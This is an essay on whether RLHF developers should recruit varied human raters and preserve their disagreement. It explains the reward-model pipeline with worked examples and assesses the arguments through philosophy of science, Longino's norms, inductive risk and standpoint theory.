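# Pluralism in reinforcement learning from human feedback: the epistemic and ethical arguments

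## How human ratings train a language model, and what pluralism would change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, towards answers that people rate well. A developer asks people to compare or score the model's answers, trains a second model to predict their judgments, and adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. The method is useful because many qualities are easy to recognise but very hard to define. For example, most people can pick the more tactful of two answers, even though nobody has a formula for tact.

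Raters do not all pick the same answer, so a developer has to decide whose judgments to collect and what to do when they conflict. The philosophers González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue for rater pluralism, meaning that developers should draw raters from varied backgrounds and let their differences affect the model. They give an epistemic reason, that varied raters lead to more accurate and less biased judgments, and an ethical one, that a model tuned by a narrow group may perpetuate existing moral biases and inequalities. Whether either reason holds depends a good deal on what a rating does in training and on which change to training is proposed.

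### One prompt through the pipeline

Before people rate its output, a language model can only continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, shows this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had no post-training, as developers call the further training, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about senators, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had post-training, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

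RLHF is now only one part of post-training. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. They then use RLHF and closely related methods for what Lambert describes as style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers increasingly use the result of the check as the reward. This somewhat narrows the dispute over pluralism, because such answers can be checked without a varied panel of raters.

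People do disagree about other prompts, such as whether the city should expand car-free streets, an example from the survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026). The model writes several candidate answers, and raters compare them. In the pipeline that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built for OpenAI's model InstructGPT and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Lambert treats this pipeline as canonical. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and nine yields 36.

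Suppose answer A favours closing more streets to cars and answer B favours keeping the present access. Each comparison produces a record of the prompt, the preferred answer and the other one, and these records make up the preference data. Wu and Bodhwani point out that raters can choose only among the answers on offer. If no answer mentions people who cannot walk far, no comparison will add that consideration to the data, whoever the raters are.

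Next the developer trains a reward model on the preference data. This is usually a copy of the language model, altered so that it outputs a single number for any answer to any prompt. Training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets it out in the form that RLHF uses:

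P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. When the scores are equal, the probability that A is chosen is one half, and it approaches 1 as r_A rises further above r_B. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

Now let 100 raters compare A with B, and let 60 prefer A. Write P for the probability that the formula assigns to A. Training minimises −60 ln P − 40 ln(1 − P), and this quantity is smallest at P = 0.6. Putting 0.6 into the formula gives a score gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. (That is exact for a reward model free to fit this one pair. A real one fits many thousands of pairs with the same parameters and will only come close.)

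The gap of 0.41 would be the same whoever the 40 were and whatever their reasons. They may have misread the answers, or they may all be people with limited mobility, who know something about car-free streets that the other 60 do not. The gap would also be 0.41 if all 100 people hardly cared and each would choose A six times out of ten. Likewise, the gap is zero both when people are evenly split and when everybody finds the two answers equally good. If the developer takes a majority vote before training, the record is the same as if all 100 had chosen A.

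In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The reward model only approximates the raters' preferences, so with enough tuning the language model will produce answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted from the score a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model. If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, the tuned model that best meets this objective gives A over B at odds of exp(0.41/β) to 1. With β at 1, the odds are 60 to 40, the same as among the raters. With β at 0.1, they are about 58 to 1, so a modest majority among raters can become near-unanimity in the answers.

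Many developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train the language model directly on the preference pairs, with a simple loss function and no reinforcement learning. The method does not change who the raters are, and its pairs contain no more information about them than the pairs used to train a reward model.

### Four proposals under one name

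González Barman and colleagues end with an agenda for developers. The agenda and the discussion before it together contain at least four proposals, all called pluralism, which apply to different parts of the pipeline.

One change is to use a varied rater pool, meaning all the raters whose judgments enter one training set. In the example, this changes who the 100 people are. A different 100 might split 45 to 55, which would make the gap about −0.20 and push tuning towards B. The procedure after the comparisons stays the same. The hard part is deciding which differences between raters count. González Barman and colleagues name gender, ethnicity, age, social class and nationality as natural candidates, but concede that a panel truly representative of the world's population is hardly feasible. They suggest testing pools that slightly over-represent marginalised groups to see how much the model's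 answers change.

A developer could also keep the same pool of raters but preserve their disagreement in the data, by storing the 60–40 split, or each rater's choice along with some facts about the rater, instead of a majority verdict. González Barman and colleagues would go further. They would have some raters judge as liberals and others as leftists or conservatives, and ask none of them for balance, because they expect balance to emerge from training on many clear, conflicting positions. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't guarantee this, since a single reward model still reduces those conflicting judgments to one gap between two responses' scores.

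A varied panel that writes the raters' instructions would influence training earlier. These instructions decide a lot. Those for InstructGPT listed protected classes of people, gave examples of harm, and prioritized helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. González Barman and colleagues want a panel with many perspectives to decide on such principles and handle hard cases that come up later. They accept that some values, such as racist and sexist ones, should not guide the instructions, and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point for deciding which values to exclude.

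The remaining proposal is to train several reward models, perhaps one for each group or each value, so that the 40 are the majority in their own model. Somebody still has to settle the conflict later, by combining the scores or deciding which reward model should govern which answer.

A developer can adopt any of these changes without the rest, and some of them interfere with each other. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) distinguish prescriptive instructions, which spell out one interpretation so that departures from it count as noise, from descriptive ones, which let each rater interpret a word like "harmful" so that disagreement counts as information. If a varied panel writes detailed prescriptive instructions, the raters' own backgrounds affect the ratings less, and a varied pool of raters should make less difference. It should still make some difference,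 since Kirk and colleagues note that raters continue to disagree even under detailed guidelines. Similarly, an experiment that supports using several reward models is weak evidence for a varied pool.

All four proposals concern what goes into training. Pluralism in what comes out is a separate property, and Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define three forms of it:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, here the cases for expanding car-free streets, for expanding them with exemptions and for leaving access as it is.
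- Steerable pluralism: the model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as the needs of people with limited mobility.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so that if half the city wants expansion, half of its answers do too.

A model's answers can reflect a wider or narrower range of views than its raters hold. Raters who all resemble one another might still reward answers that lay out several views, and Sorensen and colleagues allow that ordinary RLHF may push towards Overton pluralism to the extent that users like such answers. A very mixed pool of raters can also train a model that gives everyone answer A.

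### What a rating is for

Whether losing the 40 is a fault depends on what the developer wanted from the raters. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a rating can play three roles, and that developers rarely make clear which one they intend.

In the first role, extension, raters apply the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to review. A rater who departs from the developer's view has made a mistake, and the developer can freely overrule it. In the role of evidence, a rating gives the developer a reason to believe something, either about a matter of fact (is this the right dose?) or about what some population thinks (do people here find this word offensive?). In the role of authority, a rating gives the developer a reason to act because of who the raters are, even if the developer remains unpersuaded. Coyne likens raters in this role to a "mini-legislature".

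Each role leads to a different pipeline. Developers commonly check raters against "gold-standard" labels, which the developer's staff set in advance, or measure how often raters agree with one another. Coyne argues that neither check is neutral.

| Role of the rating | Choosing raters | Checking their work | Combining their judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | Gold-standard labels; agreement between raters | One verdict is usually enough |
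| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or expertise | Agreement between raters | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a population's views | A representative sample, or people who know the population well | Neither check fits | Keep the shares, such as 60–40 |
| Authority | A random, representative selection | Neither check fits | An open moral question; majority rule is a starting point |

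Rater diversity serves no purpose under extension. Coyne calls worries about it misplaced here, and would expect the raters to resemble the developer's staff. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose makers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences as researchers. Diversity can still matter if the developer wants to follow a community's standards, because raters who know those standards are then more useful than raters who know the developer. The case is then one of evidence rather than extension.

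Where ratings are evidence about facts, diversity is justified only if it improves accuracy. If the 40 are wrong, a majority vote does no harm. But if the question is whether a car-free street cuts some people off from their doctor, the people it would cut off may know best. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in certain social positions are often better placed to anticipate harms to themselves. On this argument, the pool needs enough people of each relevant kind but doesn't need to match the census.

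Proportions matter when ratings are used as evidence of what a population thinks. If raters split 60–40, that split is what the developer wanted to find out, and a single verdict discards it. If the pool of raters leaves out a group, the ratings misrepresent the population, and Coyne also counts the omission as a harm to that group. This use of ratings also assumes that they record opinions people actually hold.

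If raters' judgments are treated as authoritative, rather than as either kind of evidence, a diverse pool must also help give the raters standing to decide. Taking a rating job does not give anyone a say over other people's technology. On Coyne's account, that standing must come from representative selection and the developer's consent to be bound by the raters' judgments. Whether those two conditions are enough is a question for political philosophy.

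The roles of evidence and authority combine fairly well. People accept a jury's verdict, for example, partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because of how a court selects them. Authority and extension do not combine well, because a developer that screens out raters who disagree with its staff cannot then present the rest as speaking for the public. Coyne worries that a developer might do this, and so seem to hand over responsibility for harmful answers while keeping nearly all of the control.

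Coyne recommends running a separate pipeline for each kind of question. Tone would fall under extension, medication doses under evidence about facts, offensive song lyrics under evidence about a community's views, and political controversy under authority. The last assignment is the most open to dispute. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Coyne grants that there is a fact of the matter but holds that refusing to state it raises a question of democratic legitimacy. One can accept the three roles and still think that a fact anyone can check should not be put to a vote.

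The agenda of González Barman and colleagues gives raters several roles at once. They propose, for instance, giving more weight to raters with relevant expertise and a record of trustworthiness. That makes sense if ratings are evidence about facts, but it is hard to justify if raters are there to represent the public. Over-representing marginalised groups could help find hidden harms, but it would distort an opinion poll unless the developer corrected for it afterwards. If raters are there to exercise authority, over-representation needs a separate justification, perhaps that small groups deserve more influence than their numbers would give them. The epistemic argument for pluralism therefore needs evidence that varied raters judge more accurately, or that their ratings describe a population faithfully. Anyone making the ethical argument has to explain what a developer owes to people outside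 the pool, and why those people should accept what the pool decides.

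## Philosophical argument: criticism from different viewpoints

González Barman and colleagues expect varied raters to judge better for much the same reason that mixed scientific communities do: people with different outlooks notice each other's mistakes. They borrow this from social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things, and from pluralist philosophy of science, which holds that science does better with several approaches than with one. They don't number their premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

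1. Groups produce knowledge, and how well they do it depends on how they organise the work, including how they handle their members' values.
2. The blind spots and bad assumptions in one viewpoint often become visible only by contrast with another.
3. People's viewpoints differ systematically with their social position.
4. Rating a model's answers is a way of producing knowledge, or close enough to one for the same standards to apply.
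5. So a developer who brings raters from different social positions into a well-organised process will get more reliable and less biased ratings.

Their example of organisation is a firm assessing its own strengths and weaknesses. It gets a better picture by hearing from staff at every level than from top management alone, because nobody in the firm knows everything about it. Their example of contrast is the Covid-19 pandemic, when social scientists and managers of retirement homes helped expose problematic assumptions in pandemic modelling. The claim about social position has its own literature in standpoint theory. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a developer could also recruit directly for differences of outlook.

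An important difference is that people in both examples could hear each other's views and change their minds, while RLHF raters mostly can't.

### What Mill, Feyerabend and Chang argued

The idea that contrast exposes error goes back at least to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that a suppressed opinion may be true or partly true. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it will hold the correct view as a prejudice, without knowing the grounds for it. He wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest, not just from their own teachers, even if the teachers summarize them fairly.

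Paul Feyerabend applied the idea to scientific theories in *Against Method* (1975). He argued that scientists sometimes cannot find the facts that count against a theory until they have a rival theory. His main example is Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a fluid. The jitter conflicts with the strict form of the second law of thermodynamics, but physicists couldn't have established this just by watching the particles. They needed the kinetic theory of heat to understand the jitter and know what to measure. A rater who picks one answer over another hasn't supplied a rival of this kind, a worked-out theory with its own predictions.

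Hasok Chang's *Is Water H2O?* (2012) defends maintaining several "systems of practice" in one science, which are ways of working with their own concepts, methods and aims. Chang thinks, for instance, that chemists gave up the phlogiston theory of combustion too early. He distinguishes the benefits of tolerating several systems from the benefits of letting them interact. Toleration leaves a science with alternatives if its favoured system fails, and lets different systems serve different purposes. Interaction lets them compete, borrow from each other and sometimes combine.

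This distinction is useful for RLHF because the benefits of toleration can be had without debate, as long as the systems stay separate. Chang's argument therefore gives some support to training several reward models side by side, and much less to training a single model on everyone's ratings.

Kitcher (2002), in *The Third Way*, a review of Helen Longino's *The Fate of Knowledge*, distinguishes two kinds of failure that a variety of viewpoints should fix. In the Millian Problem, nobody considers the correct hypothesis because the people likely to think of it are not taking part. Before the 1970s, for example, primatologists studied dominance mostly as aggression between males. Female primatologists then showed that apparently subordinate males could have considerable reproductive success by befriending females. In the Interest Problem, the accepted results are accurate but address the concerns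 of only some people, as when medical research concentrates on the diseases of rich countries.

A varied pool of raters can't address the Millian Problem if they only compare answers, because the model has already written the candidates. It can help with the Interest Problem, because raters can show which of several accurate answers is useful to them. González Barman and colleagues suggest also letting raters add new responses and written comments, which would address the Millian Problem but take more time and cost more than comparing answers.

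### Do moral values spoil objectivity?

Someone might welcome varied raters as a check on factual mistakes but still object to including their moral values. González Barman and colleagues answer with the work of the philosopher Heather Douglas, mainly *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), including the argument from inductive risk. Evidence rarely settles a question completely, so somebody has to decide how much is enough, and that decision should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong in either direction.

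Suppose a rater has to decide whether to flag an answer about combining two medicines as dangerous. Let p be the probability, on the evidence, that the answer is dangerous. Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous answer and F the cost of flagging a safe one. Flagging has the lower expected cost when

pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If a rater thinks that missing a faulty answer and wrongly flagging a sound one are equally bad, she should flag an answer when p, the probability that it is faulty, is above 0.5. If she thinks a miss is nine times worse, she should flag it when p is above 0.1. Two raters who agree that p is 0.3 can therefore give opposite labels without either making a factual mistake. Telling them both to stick to the facts won't resolve the disagreement. The developer can specify in the instructions how much worse a miss is, which is itself a value judgment,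 or leave that judgment to the raters.

In Douglas's account of inductive risk, values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but they may not replace evidence. The argument therefore does not justify a rater who marks a claim as accurate because she would like it to be true.

González Barman and colleagues also use two of the eight senses of objectivity that Douglas distinguishes. Value-neutral objectivity requires an individual thinker to take a position that is balanced or neutral across a range of values, though Douglas allows them to leave out extreme positions such as racist ones. Interactive objectivity comes from open discussion in a group whose members differ, including in their values. On this view, moral differences can make a result more trustworthy, because people with other values are most likely to notice when someone's values have distorted the reasoning.

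That seems a good answer to the general charge that values and objectivity are incompatible. But it covers only the cases Douglas describes, in which a person weighs several values or a group argues. Ratings from people who have different values and never spoke to one another lack interactive objectivity.

### Is rating a way of producing knowledge?

Another objection is to the premise that rating produces knowledge. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots", which reproduce statistical patterns without tracking the truth. González Barman and colleagues largely accept that description, but they still apply theories of knowledge because they are analysing RLHF as a method of design. Developers use RLHF to make answers look like those of a knowledgeable person, so it is reasonable and useful to examine it by the standards for knowledge.

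The reply is weaker than it needs to be, because a model can look knowledgeable and still be wrong. González Barman and colleagues themselves warn that raters may prefer a simple answer to a scientifically adequate one. Raters may also mark down an honest "I don't know", which teaches the model to invent something. A better reply is that a rater's judgment can be right or wrong whatever the model is. If a rater approves a dangerous dose, she has made a mistake, whether or not the model knows any medicine.

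This defends the premise only for ratings that are judgments about something. Coyne points out that developers can ask raters which answer they prefer without seeking evidence about anything. The premise also does not hold where raters only extend the developer's judgment. The epistemic argument therefore applies much better to ratings of accuracy, harm and likely consequences than to ratings of tone.

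### Longino's norms and the rating pipeline

The argument's conclusion refers to "a well-organised process", and Longino gives the most developed account of such a process. Scientists interpret evidence through background assumptions, and people who share an assumption rarely notice it. According to Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science*, mixed communities therefore have greater potential for objectivity, because their members' different assumptions help them to recognise, scrutinise and modify their own. But Longino does not think variety is enough. Rolin (2021) lists the norms that *The Fate of Knowledge* adds: publicly recognised venues for criticism, uptake of criticism, shared standards, and tempered equality of intellectual authority.

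The ordinary rating pipeline has hardly any venues for criticism. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) describes raters completing dozens of microtasks for pipelines that enforce agreement, because the training method assumes a single target. Partial exceptions include the shared chat room where the InstructGPT researchers answered raters' questions about edge cases, and the Slack channel where Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with raters in 2022. Coyne worries that the Slack channel diluted the raters' judgments with the researchers' own. If so, criticism went mostly from the researchers to the raters.

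Uptake means that a community changes its views in response to criticism. A rater whose choice loses a majority vote usually never learns that it lost or why the others disagreed, and they never learn what she noticed. The InstructGPT researchers revised their instructions during the project, partly in response to raters' feedback, but the researchers decided which changes to make.

Of Longino's norms, the pipeline comes closest to meeting the one on shared standards, because developers give raters written instructions. But Longino wants people to be able to appeal to the standards when they criticise each other, and to criticise the standards too. Raters who don't talk to each other and can't amend the instructions can do neither. It is also often unclear which standard raters share. Coyne notes that InstructGPT's raters, who were instructed to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful,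 and harmless", could have applied company policy, their own understanding of those words or their community's.

Longino's tempered equality means that everyone gets a serious hearing, though expertise may still count. Kitcher complains that she says little about how to do the tempering. In RLHF, the reward model treats all raters' comparisons alike, which looks egalitarian. But Coyne reports that the InstructGPT researchers used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off when choosing raters, so people who often disagreed with the researchers were less likely to be hired.

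These details come from 2022, and developers have published little about many later pipelines. González Barman and colleagues do document one change, which made the pool of raters more varied but reduced contact even further. ChatGPT users can approve or reject answers with a button, and by January 2024 they were doing so from 193 countries. They are a far more varied group than InstructGPT's team of about 40 contractors, but they lack the chat room that the contractors had.

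A developer could reasonably reply that raters may only supply data, like respondents to an opinion survey. Nobody expects survey respondents to debate each other, or accuses the survey of violating norms of inquiry because they don't. Longino's norms would then apply to the community of researchers who collect the data, publish methods and criticise each other's papers.

Treating ratings as data is probably right for many pipelines, but Longino's argument then supports variety among the researchers who interpret the ratings. The case for varied raters must rest on something else, such as statistical arguments about sampling or independent errors. Her argument does directly support a varied panel that discusses hard cases and can rewrite the instructions, but it gives little support to a varied pool of raters who do neither.

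### What isolated raters can still add

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They introduce the term "perspectival homogenization" for cases where part of an AI system's design, evaluation or alignment excludes or weakens relevant disagreement. A majority vote excludes the minority's view, and an average weakens it. A developer can also cause the problem by recruiting too few raters with the relevant perspective, or by publishing only the combined labels.

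The term "perspectival homogenization" applies to how people build a single system. If ten companies each ignored a different minority, all ten systems would have this problem, but they might make different mistakes. Fazelpour and Fleisher want developers to look for it at each step instead of waiting for biased outputs. The team that collects the labels can control how it handles disagreement but often cannot know how the final model will behave.

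Fazelpour and Fleisher regard the harm as both ethical and epistemic. In a dataset about hate speech, a majority vote can remove the judgments of the people who best recognise the abuse, making the resulting system less accurate and less fair to them. However, the definition depends heavily on what counts as "relevant". Fazelpour and Fleisher agree that plenty of disagreement isn't worth keeping, so critics who call a majority vote homogenizing also need to identify what knowledge it lost.

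Their most important claim for RLHF is that developers cannot gain the benefits of disagreement just by recruiting more varied raters or aggregating their judgments better. Most of the mechanisms they describe require people to interact, so they cannot help a rater who works alone and expects no reply. People in socially uniform groups tend to assume that the others know what they know, and so fail to share important information. They also feel more pressure to conform. Someone who faces an opponent expects to give reasons, so she looks for better ones and examines the opponent's case more carefully. For instance, groups that disagree do better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule.

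But the claim is slightly too strong, even on Fazelpour and Fleisher's own account. They also observe that people from different backgrounds bring different knowledge and rules of thumb, which makes their errors less correlated, and isolated raters can provide this benefit. They also treat disagreement as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable a judgment is. If well-informed raters split over an answer, a developer should be less confident in either label, even if the raters have never met, though the developer does need to keep a record of the split.

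Fazelpour and Fleisher give an example of what is lost when evaluators work in isolation. An evaluator notices a privacy risk in a model's output that everyone else has missed, because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. If the developer collects only a yes or no, she looks like an outlier and is outvoted. Letting her add a sentence of explanation would allow the others to check her concern. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore suggest collecting reasons along with judgments, and showing people opposing views where that is likely to be most valuable. Either takes far fewer resources than convening a committee for every prompt.

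The privacy example also illustrates Fazelpour and Fleisher's claim that disagreement matters in tasks that have correct answers, where AI researchers commonly assume it is just noise. They point out that domain experts disagree in meaningful ways when they label clinical data, and that finding a system's vulnerabilities takes several kinds of expertise. They expect variety to help most when a task is complex or uncertain or depends on local knowledge, and say it may make little difference to routine tasks that need little skill.

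This seems right, and it corrects the habit of reserving pluralism for moral and political prompts. It also means a developer can't tell whether disagreement among raters is noise just from knowing that the question is factual.

### Partisan raters

The proposal to have raters judge openly as liberals, leftists or conservatives goes against normal practice. González Barman and colleagues expect it to produce more honest and consistent ratings, because people could judge from their real perspective instead of guessing what a neutral rater would say. In their view, the opposing perspectives would also act as checks and balances, "arguably" producing more robust outputs.

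Mill would have approved of seeking feedback from people with different viewpoints, since he wanted to hear opinions from people who really held them. He would presumably not have approved of assigning the conservative role to a liberal. However, Mill's partisans had to answer each other, while these raters only submit ratings, and it is far from obvious that a developer can achieve balance by adding the ratings up.

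The prompt about car-free streets could also have a third answer, C, that sets out both cases fairly, alongside answers A (expansion) and B (the present access). Half the raters are convinced supporters and half are convinced opponents. Each rater likes their own side's answer best, C second and the other side's answer least. The two sides therefore rank the answers in opposite orders, so all three pairs split 50–50 and the reward model gives the three answers the same score. If the starting model was equally likely to give any of them, the tuned model will still give the balanced answer only a third of the time.

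A small majority makes the problem worse. With 55 supporters and 45 opponents, and equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. If the developer tunes the model with the weak drift penalty from the earlier example (β = 0.1), the model will give A about 75% of the time, C about 20% and B about 5%. If the developer had asked the same people to reward balance and they had done so, C would have won every comparison it was in.

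Scores can give a different result from comparisons. Suppose partisans are split evenly between A and B, and each rates answers from 0 to 7, giving 7 to their own side's answer, 0 to the other side's and 5 to C, the balanced answer. A and B then average 3.5 and C averages 5, so C wins. If the partisans gave C only a 3, it would lose. The outcome depends on the rating format and on how highly each side rates a compromise.

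Even when the middle answer wins, nobody has checked whether it is true. If supporters say that car-free streets closed no shops and opponents say that they closed ten, the answer both sides object to least may well be that about five closed. Adding a hundred partisans to each side would not make that answer more accurate. Someone has to look at the records, or at least ask each side where its number came from.

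The proposal is also hard to reconcile with González Barman and colleagues' reply to the charge about objectivity. Partisan raters deliberately give up value-neutral objectivity, so any claim to objectivity must rest entirely on interactive objectivity, which requires discussion.

González Barman and colleagues recommend platforms on which raters with different perspectives discuss their ratings and revise them together, especially when their opinions initially differ widely. They mention iterative feedback and the Delphi technique, in which participants usually give their judgments anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then judge again, often over several rounds. In the example of the shops, each side would see the other's figure and the reasons for it before rating again. This would give raters a venue for criticism and some reason to respond to it, and González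 Barman and colleagues explicitly say that it fits the accounts of Longino and Douglas.

So the partisan proposal looks defensible only with the discussion rounds. González Barman and colleagues concede that discussion involves trade-offs with efficiency, but a developer could reserve it for prompts on which the first ratings differ widely. Another difficulty is that people often run Delphi studies to reach consensus, whereas González Barman and colleagues want to preserve conflicting viewpoints. Fazelpour and Fleisher criticise several participatory methods for dissolving disagreement in this way.

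If discussion among raters corrects a factual mistake, their ratings improve, and even a single reward model trained on those ratings will reflect the correction. But discussion doesn't help a single reward model represent both sides when the raters still disagree because they want different things.

### The agenda as a whole

González Barman and colleagues group their recommendations under four headings. Representation covers a transparent process, involving marginalised groups, for deciding whom the raters should represent. Guidance covers the varied panel, which would also monitor the process and could take on new members. Feedback covers distinct viewpoints and the discussion rounds. Aggregation covers extra weight for expertise and reward models that preserve differences.

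The arguments from philosophy of science support these proposals to quite different degrees. A deliberating panel and contestable feedback resemble the practices Longino and Mill had in mind. Weighting by expertise is one way to temper equality. Representation brings in people who might disagree productively, but they need the panel or the discussion rounds to do so.

Representation can also conflict with expertise. González Barman and colleagues accept that raters who don't know the subject may make a model less accurate. They cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, and ask whether a more diverse group of users might affect accuracy. The figures don't show what caused the drop, so they are not evidence for or against pluralism.

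### Should inquiry converge?

A critic could accept that disagreement helps people find mistakes and still deny that it should last. Kitcher defines monism as the view that scientists aim to contribute to "a single, complete, true account of nature". A monist can recruit varied raters but will expect them to eventually agree. On this view, if they don't, somebody is wrong or the work isn't finished, and training a model to reproduce the disagreement would preserve an error.

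Mill's view offers little defense against this objection. He expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved, and he valued argument partly because it helps people reach agreement. Feyerabend and Chang would reject the objection more firmly, since both thought that science loses something when a single approach takes over.

Kitcher held a version of monism in 1993 and later gave it up. He doubts that the idea of a complete true account of nature is coherent, and thinks scientists want a set of partial accounts that serve human needs. He compares these accounts to good maps. A map has to be accurate, but people decide what it should show and how precisely, and two accurate maps of one city can look nothing alike. He accepts pluralism in this modest sense, but finds Longino's stronger claim, that acceptable accounts may not be reconcilable, too obscure to assess.

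Modest pluralism justifies consulting varied raters about what an answer should cover, but not keeping contradictory claims of fact. Fazelpour and Fleisher make a related distinction about a model's answers. A balanced presentation may be best when competing views are equally justified, but when there is a justified consensus, equal time would give outlying views too much weight. Similarly, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes that developers first set an objective floor that a model must not fall below, and allow pluralism only above it.

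Some apparent contradictions also disappear once people say what they mean. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) gives a case in which "1957" and "1963" are both acceptable answers under different frames, but choosing a single winner keeps only 1957. A question about when Malaysia was founded could work like this, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and the larger federation of Malaysia was formed in 1963. Raters who discussed it briefly would probably agree on an answer that gave both dates and explained the difference. A monist should like that answer as much as a pluralist does, but a majority vote between the two dates could not produce it.

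## Philosophical argument: social position and what raters can know

Even if people with different outlooks notice each other's mistakes, a developer still has to decide whose outlooks to include. González Barman and colleagues suggest using social position to decide, and add that marginalised groups can be especially good at finding hidden problems in a claim. Both ideas come from standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers and sociologists developed out of Marxist thought in the 1970s and 1980s.

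Standpoint theory gives a developer a reason to seek out certain raters, but that reason fits demographic quotas rather badly. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, doubts that any of the theory's advocates ever believed that oppressed people are always right, though it is easy to caricature the theory that way.

### Three claims about knowledge

The least controversial claim is that knowledge is situated, meaning that people's place in society shapes and limits what they know. For Wylie, a social location is a place in a system of power. It affects the work people do, whom they deal with, and the concepts they have for making sense of their experience.

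Standpoint theorists add that some marginalised social positions give people an advantage in answering some questions. Wylie illustrates this with Blanche, a Black domestic worker in Barbara Neely's murder mystery *Blanche on the Lam*. The rich white family that employs Blanche talks in front of her as if she weren't there, so she hears things that others don't. To make a living, she has to judge her employers' characters quickly and correctly. She can check her guesses with other domestic workers, and she has no stake in the family's flattering account of itself. Blanche is fictional, so her case isn't evidence that such advantages are common, but it shows how one could arise.

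The remaining claim is that people have to achieve a standpoint. Fazelpour and Fleisher describe a standpoint as a set of concepts, skills and habits of attention that people develop together by reflecting on a form of oppression and resisting it. Members of the oppressed group are more likely to achieve one, but membership doesn't guarantee it. Outsiders can also achieve one if they reflect on the group's circumstances and take part in its discussions. *Standpoint Then and Now* describes a more practical reading, in which a standpoint consists of beliefs and skills that help some people reach their social and political goals. On this reading too, nobody has a standpoint automatically, because people must find out what helps.

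Sandra Harding, one of the main architects of standpoint theory, concluded that research, especially on power, should begin with the lives of marginalised people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* counts this rule among the theory's principal claims. Because the rule concerns where questions come from, it applies more naturally in RLHF to writing prompts and instructions than to choosing between two finished answers.

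Kristen Intemann asked in 2010 what still separated standpoint theory from views like Longino's, which rely on criticism within a varied community. One difference she found was that Longino's side looks for people with different values and interests, while standpoint theorists look for people in different social positions, because these give them different experiences. A developer following Longino's view could recruit raters with a questionnaire about their opinions, while one following standpoint theory would need to know about their life experiences.

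### What happened in primatology

González Barman and colleagues support the claim about advantage with an example Kitcher also uses, the revision of male-centred primatology. They say the bias became apparent only when more women entered the field, because their position in patriarchal societies had made them sensitive to it.

The primatologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy took part in that revision. Her *Empathy, Polyandry, and the Myth of the Coy Female* (1986) traces part of the bias to the geneticist Angus John Bateman's 1948 experiments on fruit flies. Bateman put three to five flies of each sex in glass containers, let them breed, and used inherited markings to work out the parentage. Over 64 experiments, 21% of males fathered no offspring, compared with 4% of females who had none. The most successful male had nearly three times as many offspring as the most successful female. Bateman concluded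 that a male could always gain by mating again and a female mostly couldn't, so in nearly all species males would be eager and females passive and choosy. Robert Trivers built on this in a 1972 essay that became the second most cited paper in sociobiology, the evolutionary study of social behaviour.

Many animals didn't fit the theory. A lioness on heat may mate 100 times a day with several partners. Evidence that female monkeys and apes sought out several males had been building since the 1960s, yet Hrdy dates serious theoretical interest in such behaviour to about 1979. She attributes the delay to the theory itself, under which the behaviour should not have existed, so there was no framework for studying it and nobody could expect to get a doctorate or a job by doing so.

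Hrdy believes that women researchers were critical in overcoming this block, and takes seriously the idea that they empathised with other females. But the first langur she saw, the monkey she went on to study on and off for nearly ten years, was a female leaving her group to solicit males elsewhere, and the behaviour seemed strange and incomprehensible to her "Harvard-trained eyes". She came to understand it through fieldwork rather than by being a woman, which fits the claim about achievement much better than the idea that women simply see more.

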